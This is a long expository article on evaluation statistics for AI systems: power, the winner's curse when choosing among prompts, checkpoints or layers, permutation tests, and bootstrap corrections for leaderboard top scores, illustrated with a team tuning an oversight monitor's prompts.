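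Kotawala compared five small open models on four tests from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, for a total of 40 pairwise comparisons. Eleven were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of 2 points or less. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved, rising to six after the correction for subjects. Other ways of grouping the questions left between five and nine unresolved.

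Two models that scored 0.46 points apart on a 10,042-question test show how the resolution ratio differs from a significance test. The p-value was 0.049 by one standard method and 0.054 by another, and the ratio was about one half. Any result that only just reaches significance has a ratio near one half, because the significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors is well short of 2.80. If the true gap equals the observed one, a repeat of the test would be significant only about half the time.

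Kotawala acknowledges that the ratio has limits. For a single pair, it is just the p-value on another scale. A low ratio doesn't show that two models are equal, nor does it overturn a significant result. The ratio also uses the observed gap, which in a small test may be far from the true one, so it cannot replace a target fixed in advance. A developer planning a benchmark should put the smallest gap that matters into the formula.

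### When items are expensive

Many teams don't have the resources to test 620 items, especially with several runs of each. A single agent task may take hours of computing, and an expert may need as long to label the transcript. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early paper on coding agents, reported mostly single runs because its tests were expensive. It did repeat its main setup six times, and the overall score stayed between 17.3% and 18.7%. But the agent solved 33% of the tasks at least once across the six runs, so the set of tasks it solved varied considerably from run to run.

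Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Across 60,000 attempts at tasks, an unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points over ten runs of the benchmark. With typical variation, one full run per agent is usually enough to detect a 10-point gain, but a 2-point gain takes about nine and a 1-point gain takes 36, or 18,000 attempts. Bjarnason and colleagues accept that the cost is a real concern for academic groups, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run.

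Those figures account only for random variation between runs on the same 500 tasks, so nine runs may not be enough to predict a 2-point gain on new tasks. If Miller's assumed variance between questions applied here, even unlimited runs could not reliably detect a gain smaller than about 4 points on new tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each pairing it studied 52 times on a single task. This design measures variation on that task very well but gives almost no information about other tasks.

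Wang's results are more encouraging for teams that compare similar versions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs an observed gap of about 11 points for significance. Either pairing or averaging many answers per problem reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4 points. The gaps detectable with 80% power are about 40% larger than these significance thresholds. In one comparison of two models trained from the same starting point, the noise from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the noise from using a single answer per question. Two prompts for the same monitor may be similar enough to benefit in the same way, which the team could check by running each prompt several times on its 60 transcripts. Wang's data all come from tests of whether answers are correct, so the result may not apply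 to other kinds of scores.

Wang also considers the argument that very hard agent tasks need no large sample because nobody could solve them by guessing. One solution to a famous open problem would be convincing evidence that a system has a capability. But once two systems both solve some of the tasks, deciding which is better takes the usual number of items.

Bayesian methods can make fuller use of scarce data. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends collecting more answers only until the intervals are narrow enough, and reports reliable comparisons on mathematics contests with far fewer samples. This mainly reduces how many times each question must be answered, and doesn't make a small set of questions more representative.

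A hierarchical model analyses several related comparisons together. If a team tests the same two monitors on transcripts from five kinds of agent, the model estimates the gain for each kind and pulls each estimate towards the overall average, especially when there is little data for that kind. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, used this approach to compare two classifiers across many datasets. The approach reduced estimation error and gave a probability that the two classifiers were practically equivalent, which an ordinary significance test cannot provide.

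Past experience can play a similar role for a single set. Suppose the team's earlier prompt revisions usually changed accuracy by about 3 points, up or down, with no overall tendency to help. Combining that history with the observed 10-point gain gives a best estimate of about a 2-point improvement and roughly an 80% chance that the new prompt is better. These figures still ignore the choice among eight. This answer is more useful than "not significant", but much of it comes from the assumption about earlier revisions. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) therefore advises researchers to state such assumptions and, in most cases, justify them. Arawjo, whose own software mostly uses non-Bayesian methods, thinks the greater danger is that evaluators report no uncertainty at all.

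When the budget is still too small to detect a difference that matters, the general advice is to narrow the claim or give no verdict. Jarmak, for example, found one coding setup ahead of another by 0.054 on five tasks, mostly because of a 0.300 lead on one of them. After three runs of each setup, the overall lead fell to 0.0035 and the lead on that task vanished. Jarmak concluded that the data did not support an effect, and limited even that conclusion to the five tasks.

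A weaker claim can still support a decision. An 80% chance of improvement may be enough reason to try the new prompt if it costs no more to run and the change is easy to reverse, but it would be a poor reason to retire another safeguard.

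## Why the best of several scores is too high

The power calculations ignored the winner's curse, although the team had picked the best new prompt from eight.

### How choosing the highest score inflates it

A fair die averages 3.5. If someone rolls eight dice and keeps the highest, the result averages about 5.7, although no die is better than another. The highest of several evaluation scores tends to be too high for the same reason.

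Suppose K variants of a monitor all have the same true accuracy, θ. On a set of n items, the score of variant k is:

score = θ + SE × Z_k

Here SE is the standard error of a single score, and Z_k is the variant's luck on this set, measured in standard errors. Luck roughly follows a bell curve and averages zero, so the score of any variant chosen before scoring is unbiased. The highest score is θ plus SE times the largest of the K values of Z. That largest value is above zero on average, at 0.56 for two variants, 1.42 for eight, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

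For a monitor with 75% accuracy, the standard error on 60 transcripts is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 60), or 5.6 points. If the sampling errors in the eight prompts' scores were independent, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average (5.6 × 1.42).

As in the paired comparison, however, prompts tested on the same transcripts share some of their luck. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) uses a decomposition by Owen and Steck to show what this does. If any two scores have correlation ρ, then:

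Z_k = √ρ × shared luck + √(1 − ρ) × own luck

The shared part averages zero and moves all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which variant wins. Choosing the highest score favours only a variant's own luck, so the excess shrinks to √(1 − ρ) times its value for independent scores.

Two prompts with accuracy p and correlation ρ disagree on a share d = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) of items. With d at 20% and p at 75%, 1 − ρ is 0.53, so the correlation is about 0.47. The excess is then 8 × √0.53, or about 6 points. Version 1's score is unbiased because nobody selected it, so if none of the eight prompts were any better, selection alone would still produce an expected lead of about 6 points over version 1, compared with the 10 observed. This assumes that every pair of prompts disagrees about as often as these two.

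The other 4 points may not be real, because the lead varies from one search to the next. With nine equally good prompts, it would reach 10 points or more in roughly a quarter of searches, compared with about 7% for a single new prompt.

Combining the two formulas gives a shortcut. The excess is the average largest Z multiplied by √(d / 2n), so the team needs to know only the number of variants, the disagreement rate and the number of items. With 20% disagreement, the excess in percentage points is:

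| Equally good variants | 60 items | 300 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 10.2 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

A team that tests 100 prompts with no real benefit on 60 transcripts should expect the best one to show a 10-point gain. This excess grows slowly with the number of prompts, and quadrupling the number of transcripts halves it. Even with the 620 transcripts needed to detect a 5-point gain, the best of eight such prompts would score about 1.8 points too high on average.

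These figures assume that the team wrote all the prompts before scoring any of them. If the team used earlier results to decide what to try next (adaptive reuse), the excess could be larger.

### When the variants are not equally good

The top score exceeds the best variant's true accuracy by the most, on average, when all the variants are equally good. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove that real differences between variants can only reduce this excess. A variant that is far ahead wins whichever items the team draws, so its win is little evidence that it was lucky. Successive revisions of one prompt are usually close in accuracy, so they are usually near the worst case.

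In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) measured the effect with real scores. They ran one language model in eight configurations, which differed in temperature, whether the prompt included worked examples, and whether the model reasoned step by step. They tested each configuration on every item of four benchmarks and treated the full results as the true scores. They then drew 64 items at random, picked the configuration with the highest score on those items, and repeated this 20,000 times.

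On average, the top score was 1.1 to 3.1 points higher than the true accuracy of the best configuration. With the same noise and eight equally good configurations, the gap would have been 2.5 to 5.2 points. The top-scoring configuration was not always the best one, so its score overstated its own true accuracy by slightly more, 1.6 to 3.5 points.

Giving each configuration its own eight items, for the same total of 64, raised the excess to between 7 and 19 points. Each score then rested on fewer items, and an easy or hard draw of items no longer shifted all the scores together. A team short of labelled transcripts should therefore test every configuration on all of them.

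Viakhirev and colleagues also prove a limit that doesn't assume a bell curve. If no two scores are negatively correlated, the excess for eight variants is at most seven-eighths of the square root of their summed variances. That is about 14 points in the running example, more than twice the estimate of 6. A team that has every variant's result on every item can get a closer estimate by resampling the items, as *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) does for public leaderboards.

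Trying several variants also raises the chance that at least one useless change passes a significance test. Suppose a team runs independent tests on ten useless changes, each with a 5% chance of passing. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. Lowering the threshold for each test to 0.5% brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but the winning score is still too high.

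### Checkpoints, thresholds, prompts and seeds

Many routine choices involve picking the best of several scores, though few teams think of them that way. For example, a developer who reports a probe's accuracy at its best layer has compared every layer of the model. That accuracy is an in-sample peak, meaning the highest score over a range of options, measured on the same items used to choose among them.

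The gain from picking the highest score can almost disappear on new test items. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) found this for checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. The study covered 75 training runs, most with 10 or more checkpoints. Within a typical run, the best checkpoint was 3.5 points more accurate than the worst. Chang, Zhang and Wu split the test items in half at random, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both. The chosen checkpoint led by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it and by 0.05 points on the other. Even with about 300 separate examples for choosing, they could not show that the chosen checkpoint was better than the final one.

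They also tried choosing a checkpoint without labels, by picking the one whose answers most often matched the most common answer across all checkpoints. The gap between the two halves was then only 0.31 points. This fits a formula in *The random analyst* (2026), in which selection on one measure inflates another in proportion to the correlation between the first measure and the error in the second. Choosing a monitor's prompt by some other measure, such as how consistent its verdicts are, would thus inflate its measured accuracy less than choosing by accuracy, but probably still somewhat.

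Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint doesn't always inflate the reported score. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), which trains models to describe their own hidden behaviours, chose checkpoints using the same 100 prompts on which it reported results. When the researchers repeated the choice on 200 random splits, the success rates on the unused prompts matched the reported ones in every setting. In one setting, a rival checkpoint succeeded on 99 of the 100 prompts, within a point of the reported one. When several candidates are nearly perfect, chance can raise the best score only slightly above the others.

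Picking the best of many alarm thresholds inflates the score less than picking the best of equally many independent variants. A monitor that gives each transcript a suspicion score can have thousands of possible thresholds, but they can divide 60 transcripts in at most 61 ways. Neighbouring thresholds also classify almost every transcript the same way, so their scores are highly correlated. The same is often true of neighbouring layers. In these cases, the formula for independent variants would greatly exaggerate the excess.

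A published score may be unusually high or low because of the prompt used, and readers can't tell which from that score alone. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, with many different prompts. For one model on a search task, the published score was near the top of the range across prompts, so it overstated what a user should expect. For another family of models, several published scores were near the bottom, apparently because the default prompts suited those tasks badly.

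*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) considers choosing a prompt by its average score over several runs, minus a penalty that grows with the variation in its scores. It then tests the chosen prompt on a run that wasn't used to choose it. The penalty makes it harder for an erratic prompt to win through a few lucky runs, but a team still needs the separate run to learn how good the winner is.

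The random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, can also decide the winner. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared four variants of a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler features, each trained with three seeds. On some measures, a different variant came first with each seed. This is limited evidence, since three random picks from four variants would all differ about 38% of the time, as the paper acknowledges. On nine measures, the same variant won with all three seeds. A developer who ran only one seed could not have known which measures to trust.

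### Repeating the whole search on shuffled labels

A permutation test can show whether the best score is higher than the search would produce by chance. It needs no formula for how scores at different layers or thresholds are correlated, because it repeats the actual search on data that contains no real signal.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used this test on a probe that separates true statements from false ones. The data were 45 pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as one calling the Sun a star and the other a planet. At each of 29 layers of a small language model, the method used some of the pairs to find the main direction in which the activations of paired sentences differed, then scored the remaining pairs.

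The measure was AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best layer reached 0.938.

Every layer's score came from pairs that had not been used to fit the probe at that layer, but the maximum over 29 such scores can still be too high. To measure this effect, Vicidomini followed four steps:

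1. Randomly swap the "true" and "false" labels within each pair, so that the labels no longer mean anything.
2. Rerun the whole procedure, including the search over all 29 layers.
3. Record the highest AUROC.
4. Repeat this 200 times and compare the results with the real peak.

The peaks from shuffled labels averaged 0.588, and 95% of them were below 0.664. A peak of 0.60 would therefore have been an ordinary result of the search, but a developer who compared it with 0.5 would have mistaken it for a weak signal. None of the 200 shuffles reached 0.938, so the p-value is (1 + 0) / (200 + 1), or about 0.005. The added ones count the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements. This is the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can give.

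The second step is essential because retesting only the winning layer on shuffled labels would give comparison scores centred on about 0.5, making the real peak look more surprising than it is.

Dataset size matters too. On a harder mixture of 250 pairs, the best AUROC was only 0.638, but it also had a p-value of 0.005. The same score would have been unremarkable as the best result on the 45 pairs.

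This test shows that some layer carries a signal, but it doesn't correct the estimate of the signal's strength. Subtracting 0.088, the average gain from searching the layers with shuffled labels, would probably overcorrect, because scores vary less when a probe separates the classes well. An accurate figure for the chosen layer requires testing it on new pairs.

The team with the eight prompts could run a similar test. For each transcript, it would randomly reassign the nine verdicts among version 1 and the eight new prompts. It would then record the best new prompt's lead over version 1, and repeat this several thousand times. The share of shuffles with a lead of at least 10 points is the p-value for the hypothesis that all nine prompts are equally good and interchangeable. Based on the calculation above, it should be about a quarter. That calculation assumed a correlation between the prompts,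 while the shuffles would use their actual pattern of disagreements.

### Systems that really pick the best of several answers

Some systems generate several answers to each request and then choose one. A score for the best of 16 answers can be an accurate measure of such a system, as long as the system chooses the same way in use as it did in the test.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) tests this kind of system for image generation. The system makes 16 images for each prompt, and a model that can read images picks one. The picked image passes only if two automated judges both accept it. The system passed on 58.8% of prompts, averaged over the possible sets of 16 images. In two checks on single random sets, people accepted 70.4% and 71.1% of the picked images.

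The paper distinguishes this from "pass@32", which counts a prompt as solved if any of 32 images is correct. A perfect picker would achieve that score, so it shows how much a better picker could gain, but a deployed picker has to choose without access to the right answer.

During development, the researchers in the same experiment also chose a setting called guidance, which controls how closely an image follows the prompt. They picked 7 because it had the highest best-of-16 score, but the default of 4.5 did almost as well on the test prompts. The system generates 16 new images for every user, whereas the researchers chose the guidance value once, based on scores, so that choice could have benefited from luck.

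For oversight tools, the equivalent of best-of-16 is a monitor that scores each transcript five times for suspicion and uses the highest score. This design is legitimate, and its detection rate is a fair measure if the team tests it in the same form. The team must then apply the same rule to harmless transcripts, because scoring each one five times also gives five chances of a false alarm. If the team instead runs the whole test five times and reports the best run, it is describing a monitor that nobody can deploy, because the best run can be picked only after the results are known.

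### Reporting the search along with the winner

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) made an early proposal to publish the results of the whole search. They recommended a curve that shows the best score a developer should expect after trying one setting, two settings and so on. Developers can compute it from the scores of the settings they have already tried, without extra experiments.

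The best of m independent trials is at or below a given score only if all m trials are. If a share F of settings score at or below that value, the probability that all m do is F^m. Applying this to the observed scores gives each score's probability of being the best of m. The average of the scores, weighted by these probabilities, is one point on the curve.

The curves showed that the better method can depend on how many trials are run. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings each for a simple classifier and a neural network that graded the sentiment of sentences. The simple classifier had the higher expected score below about 10 trials, and the neural network had the higher one above that. In another case, matching a published result took an expected 55 trials, or 18 days on a graphics processor, but the original paper had not reported its search. Of 50 papers sampled from a 2018 conference,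 only 10% gave the number of settings tried, while 74% gave at least some of the best settings.

In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) accepted the goal but criticized the estimate. The original method in effect draws from the observed scores with replacement, so it can pick the same trial twice. Eight such draws from eight scores include the top one only 66% of the time, which makes the estimated best too low. Drawing without replacement removes this bias. Tang and colleagues also found that bootstrap intervals around the curve, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, did so only about 70% of the time by the twentieth trial.

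In reply, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that the unbiased version varies more between searches. In simulations based on 100 real trials for each of two models, it picked the worse model more often than the original, biased version did. They therefore still recommended the original. An unbiased estimate is better for stating how good one method is, but a steadier one may be better for choosing between two.

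In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) compared two text classifiers using different samples of 25 trials. Whether one classifier's curve ever overtook the other's depended on the sample. This problem affects both versions, and the choice of estimator made little difference by comparison. They developed confidence bands that contain the entire true curve with the stated probability, so readers can see when a search was too short to settle the question.

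These curves show how much searching went into a result, but they don't remove the winner's curse. If a team tested eight equally good prompts on 60 transcripts, the expected best score would rise by about 6 points between the first prompt and the eighth through luck alone. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates the question of which candidate looked best from the question of how well the whole process of tuning and choosing would perform on fresh data. The team needs held-out transcripts to answer the second question.

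## Re-analyses of public leaderboards

A public leaderboard ranks AI systems by their scores on the same benchmark. The top score is selected from many, so it is subject to the winner's curse. Some leaderboards publish each system's result on every task. Researchers can use these results, without rerunning any system, to estimate how much luck contributed to the top scores.

### Estimating the excess by resampling

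The method that Xu and colleagues use is a form of the bootstrap. It draws many smaller benchmarks from the tasks of the real one and measures how much each draw overstates its own winner. In February 2026, the leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified had 173 entries, all tested on the same 500 software problems. For this leaderboard, the steps are:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keep every entry's result on each drawn task.
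2. Rank the 173 entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract its score on all 500.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73. Luck shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, and the real leaderboard uses all 500.

Repeating the calculation for second place, third place and so on gives a correction for each position. Each draw keeps all the entries' results on a task together, so the method accounts for luck the entries share.

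The draws are smaller than the benchmark so that accidental leads have less influence on which entry wins. If two entries are equally good, one will usually be ahead on the 500 tasks by chance. An ordinary bootstrap, which draws 500 tasks each time, reproduces that lead as if it were a real difference, so the same entry wins too many draws and the estimated excess is too small. Smaller draws reduce this bias because they are noisier.

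Xu and colleagues tested this on simulated benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores. The top score was 1.41 points too high on average. The ordinary bootstrap removed about 68% of that excess, and the bootstrap with smaller draws removed about 85%.

### How large the corrections are

Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and seven were larger than 1 point. Six of the benchmarks show what affects the size:

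| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Correction to top score (points) | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |

The two largest corrections are for the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Other factors also affect the size of the correction. Tau2 Telecom and Tau2 Retail have the same numbers of tasks and entries, but the Telecom leader scored 98% and came first in about 94% of the draws, so luck could have added little to its score.

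On SWE-bench Verified, two entries tied for first at 79.2%. The 0.90 points in the table is the average of the corrections for first and second place. The correction for first place alone is 1.12 points. Each leader came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-place entry in 26%.

Each tier groups entries that the benchmark cannot reliably order, though they may still differ in quality. For each entry, Xu and colleagues took the range of ranks that covered the middle 80% of its results across the draws. They put entries in the same tier if all their ranges had at least one rank in common. The leading tier's size of 13 depends on the method. It grows to 24 entries with 95% ranges and shrinks to four if tasks from the same software repository count as a group. Grouping tasks by repository hardly changes the first-place correction, which stays between 1.12 and 1.20 points.

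The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points. An increase that small is weak evidence that the new entry is better than the old one. The 0.90-point comparison is only a rough guide, though, because the previous record was also a winning score and was probably too high itself. Subtracting one record from the next therefore cancels part of the excess.

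### Checking the corrections

Xu and colleagues also checked the method on real results. They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranked the entries on one half, and rescored the winner on the other. They did this 200 times for each of the 14 benchmarks. On average, the winner's scores on the two halves differed by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. The errors would be smaller for a full leaderboard, because each ranking here used only half the tasks.

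The correction removes the average excess but leaves most of the ordinary sampling error. In the simulations, the root-mean-square error in the top score fell only from 1.97 to 1.55 points.

The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one population. Its proof also assumes that the entries form groups of exactly equal quality, with clear gaps between groups, which Xu and colleagues describe as a deliberate simplification. When the leader really is far ahead, the method can correct too much. In one simulation, two models had true accuracies of 50% and 60% on 500 tasks. The better model nearly always won, so the true excess was less than 0.01 points, but the average correction was 0.18 points. With draws of about 40 tasks, the average correction was 0.82 points.

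The correction can be too large or too small, and its errors are larger on small sets. When Xu and colleagues split the two 50-task benchmarks into halves of 25, the correction was 1.6 points too large for Tau2 Airline and 3.2 points too small for LiveBench instruction following. The team in the running example could apply the method by drawing 39 of its 60 transcripts at a time and multiplying the average excess by √(39/60), or 0.81, though the result would likely be off by a few points.

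### Variants that never reach the leaderboard

This method corrects only for selection among published entries. If a developer tests 20 versions of a model and publishes one, the other 19 are missing from the calculation.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where a user enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores, and a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to the leaderboard.

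For "The Leaderboard Illusion", researchers collected about 5,900 comparisons between anonymous models on Chatbot Arena from January to March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

The researchers then simulated what a developer could gain. The best of 20 variants of differing quality scored about 50 points higher than a single submission. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, they calculated a gain of 17.7 points from luck alone. Their approximate formula overestimates the gain at this number of variants, and the exact average for the largest of 50 draws gives about 14 points.

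In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed the size of the effect. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also objected that an earlier claim of 100 points or more came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. The main text of the May 2025 version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the 50-point figure, but a summary box still says that 10 variants add about 100 points.

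The two sides are fairly close on how much luck contributes but further apart on how to interpret the gain from variants that really differ. In one of the paper's examples, the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and voting luck has a standard deviation of 6.3. The best variant scores roughly 50 points above the average one. Luck accounts for only about 9% of the variance in the scores, so it explains 4 or 5 of those points. The rest comes from finding a variant that the site's users really prefer.

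LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This reasonably defends the released model's score, but it doesn't settle whether the ranking is fair. Singh and colleagues show in a simulation that a developer whose models are weaker on average can outrank a stronger rival if only the weaker developer can choose among several variants. LMArena replies that every developer may submit as many variants as its capacity allows, and that LMArena tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

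A variant that does well on Chatbot Arena may not be better elsewhere. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of data from the site. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on 500 prompts from the site, with another model as judge. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that a fixed set of prompts with an automated judge doesn't represent its live votes. The experiment still shows how a gain on one population of prompts can fail to carry over to another.

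Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But with intervals of about 21 points either side, a developer who publishes the better of two identical copies should still expect to gain about 6 points from noise alone. In a second test, two versions of a larger model that did well on different benchmarks scored 1,059 and 1,097. Real differences between the versions may explain part of that gap.

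In its first public response, LMArena said it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The software blogger Simon Willison replied that this does not answer the criticism, because a developer can wait for the scores and then release the highest-scoring variant.

LMArena's stronger argument is that users keep voting after the release. The new votes played no part in choosing the model, so they work like a held-out test. But if the site pools them with the old votes, they shrink the excess without removing it. An 11-point excess after 3,000 votes would still be about 5.5 points after 3,000 more. A score based only on votes cast after the release would avoid this problem. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, the site would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until that model had 2,000 fresh votes.

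### Evidence that reused test sets can stay reliable

Older studies looked for damage from heavy reuse of test sets and found surprisingly little. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as possible, then tested a wide range of published models on the new images.

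Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the old one, and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10. Recent models tended to lose the least, which suggests that the new images were harder, rather than that years of tuning had fitted the models to the old ones. If tuning had caused the drop, recent models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of it. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

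Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models almost regained their original ImageNet scores.

This is good evidence that the broad progress on these benchmarks was real, but it is less informative about small leads. The new test sets gave margins of error of about 1 point, too wide to reveal an excess of a few tenths of a point. A harder test set may also spread the models further apart, which could hide a little overfitting. On ImageNet, the model originally ranked first came third on the new test set, and the one originally ranked fourth came first. Xu and colleagues are concerned with such close contests, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

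A second study avoided the problem of harder images. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) analysed 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants build models to solve prediction problems. During a competition, contestants could repeatedly check their models against one held-out set, which determined a public ranking. A separate set, used only once, determined the final ranking. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting across many kinds of data and models.

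### Why this may not hold for 50 items

One explanation for these results is that models tend to make the same mistakes. Two models that are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, would both be right or both be wrong on 62.5% of images. According to *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), real ImageNet models match in this way about 25 percentage points more often than they would if their errors were independent. As with the eight prompts in the running example, this similarity reduces the winner's excess. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds, in theory and in experiments, that similarity allows a test set to be reused more times before models overfit to it. The paper leaves open whether models are equally similar on tasks other than image classification.

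The other explanation is size, which matters much more. The set that ImageNet researchers mostly used for testing has 50,000 images. The formula for the winner's excess shows how the two factors compare when someone picks the best of 100 equally good models, each 75% accurate:

| How similar the models' errors are | Excess on 50,000 items (points) | Excess on 50 items (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.5 | 15 |
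| As similar as ImageNet models | 0.3 | 9 |

Similarity reduces the excess by a factor of less than two, while the larger set reduces it by a factor of more than 30. The formula leaves out adaptive reuse, so it may understate the excess for a long line of research in which each team learned from earlier scores. But it shows why even heavy selection could produce little excess on ImageNet.

In the running example, version 1 and the best new prompt are both right or both wrong on 80% of the transcripts. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 67.5%, so the two prompts tend to make errors on the same transcripts, but their errors overlap less than those of ImageNet models. With 50,000 transcripts instead of 60, the best of eight equally good prompts would be expected to score 0.2 points above its true accuracy, instead of about 6.

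In split-half tests on small sets, Xu and colleagues picked the winner on 25 tasks and compared its score there with its score on the other 25. The winner scored higher on the tasks used to pick it, on average by 4.4 points for Tau2 Airline and 7.8 points for LiveBench instruction following. With 50 tasks, the excess should shrink by a factor of √2, to roughly 3 and 5.5 points. Many of the improvements developers hope to detect are no larger than that, so the reassuring results from ImageNet and Kaggle do not carry over to sets of this size.

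## Experiments that rescore selected winners on fresh data

Developers who tune their own systems can run the same kind of split-half check that Xu and colleagues ran on leaderboards, by choosing a winner on some items and scoring it on others. Researchers have tried this with prompts, network layers and saved checkpoints. The winner usually loses some of its lead, but the loss varies widely, and some of the apparent loss has causes other than selection.

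### Tuned prompts

A prompt tuner automates what the team in the running example did by hand. It generates many candidate prompts, scores them on sample questions and returns the best. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a method called SIREN for reporting how well tuned prompts work:

1. Let the tuner finish, then freeze the shortlist of prompts it kept.
2. Take a separate pool of questions that the tuner never used and split it in half at random.
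3. Score every shortlisted prompt on one half, and give higher-scoring prompts more weight.
4. Score the prompts on the other half and average those scores using the weights.
5. Repeat with ten random splits and average the results.

SIREN also calculates a confidence interval that accounts for how different questions would have changed both the weights and the final scores.

The main experiment used eleven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and the Math and Law questions from MMLU-Pro. It tested two tuners, a random search and the prompt-optimisation library DSPy, with four tuning budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. This gave 44 combinations of model and budget for each subject and tuner. For each one, Zhang and colleagues compared SIREN with the usual practice of scoring every shortlisted prompt on the whole pool and reporting the highest score. They also checked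 whether each method correctly showed if tuning had beaten the default prompt.

| Subject and tuner | Excess of the highest score (points) | Excess when one half chooses and the other scores (points) | Right direction, highest score | Right direction, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | 3.06 | 2.25 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Math, DSPy | 1.43 | 0.67 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | 1.90 | 1.17 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
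| Law, DSPy | 1.01 | 0.08 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

With random search, reporting the highest score seems to do no better than a coin toss, but this depends on which reference value counts as correct. All these columns use the accuracy of SIREN's own "soft" selection rule, which picks a prompt at random with probabilities equal to the weights. The weights barely differ in this experiment because each is proportional to e raised to the prompt's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. A prompt that scored 85% would get only about 1.11 times the weight of one that scored 75%. The reference value is therefore close to the average accuracy of the whole shortlist.

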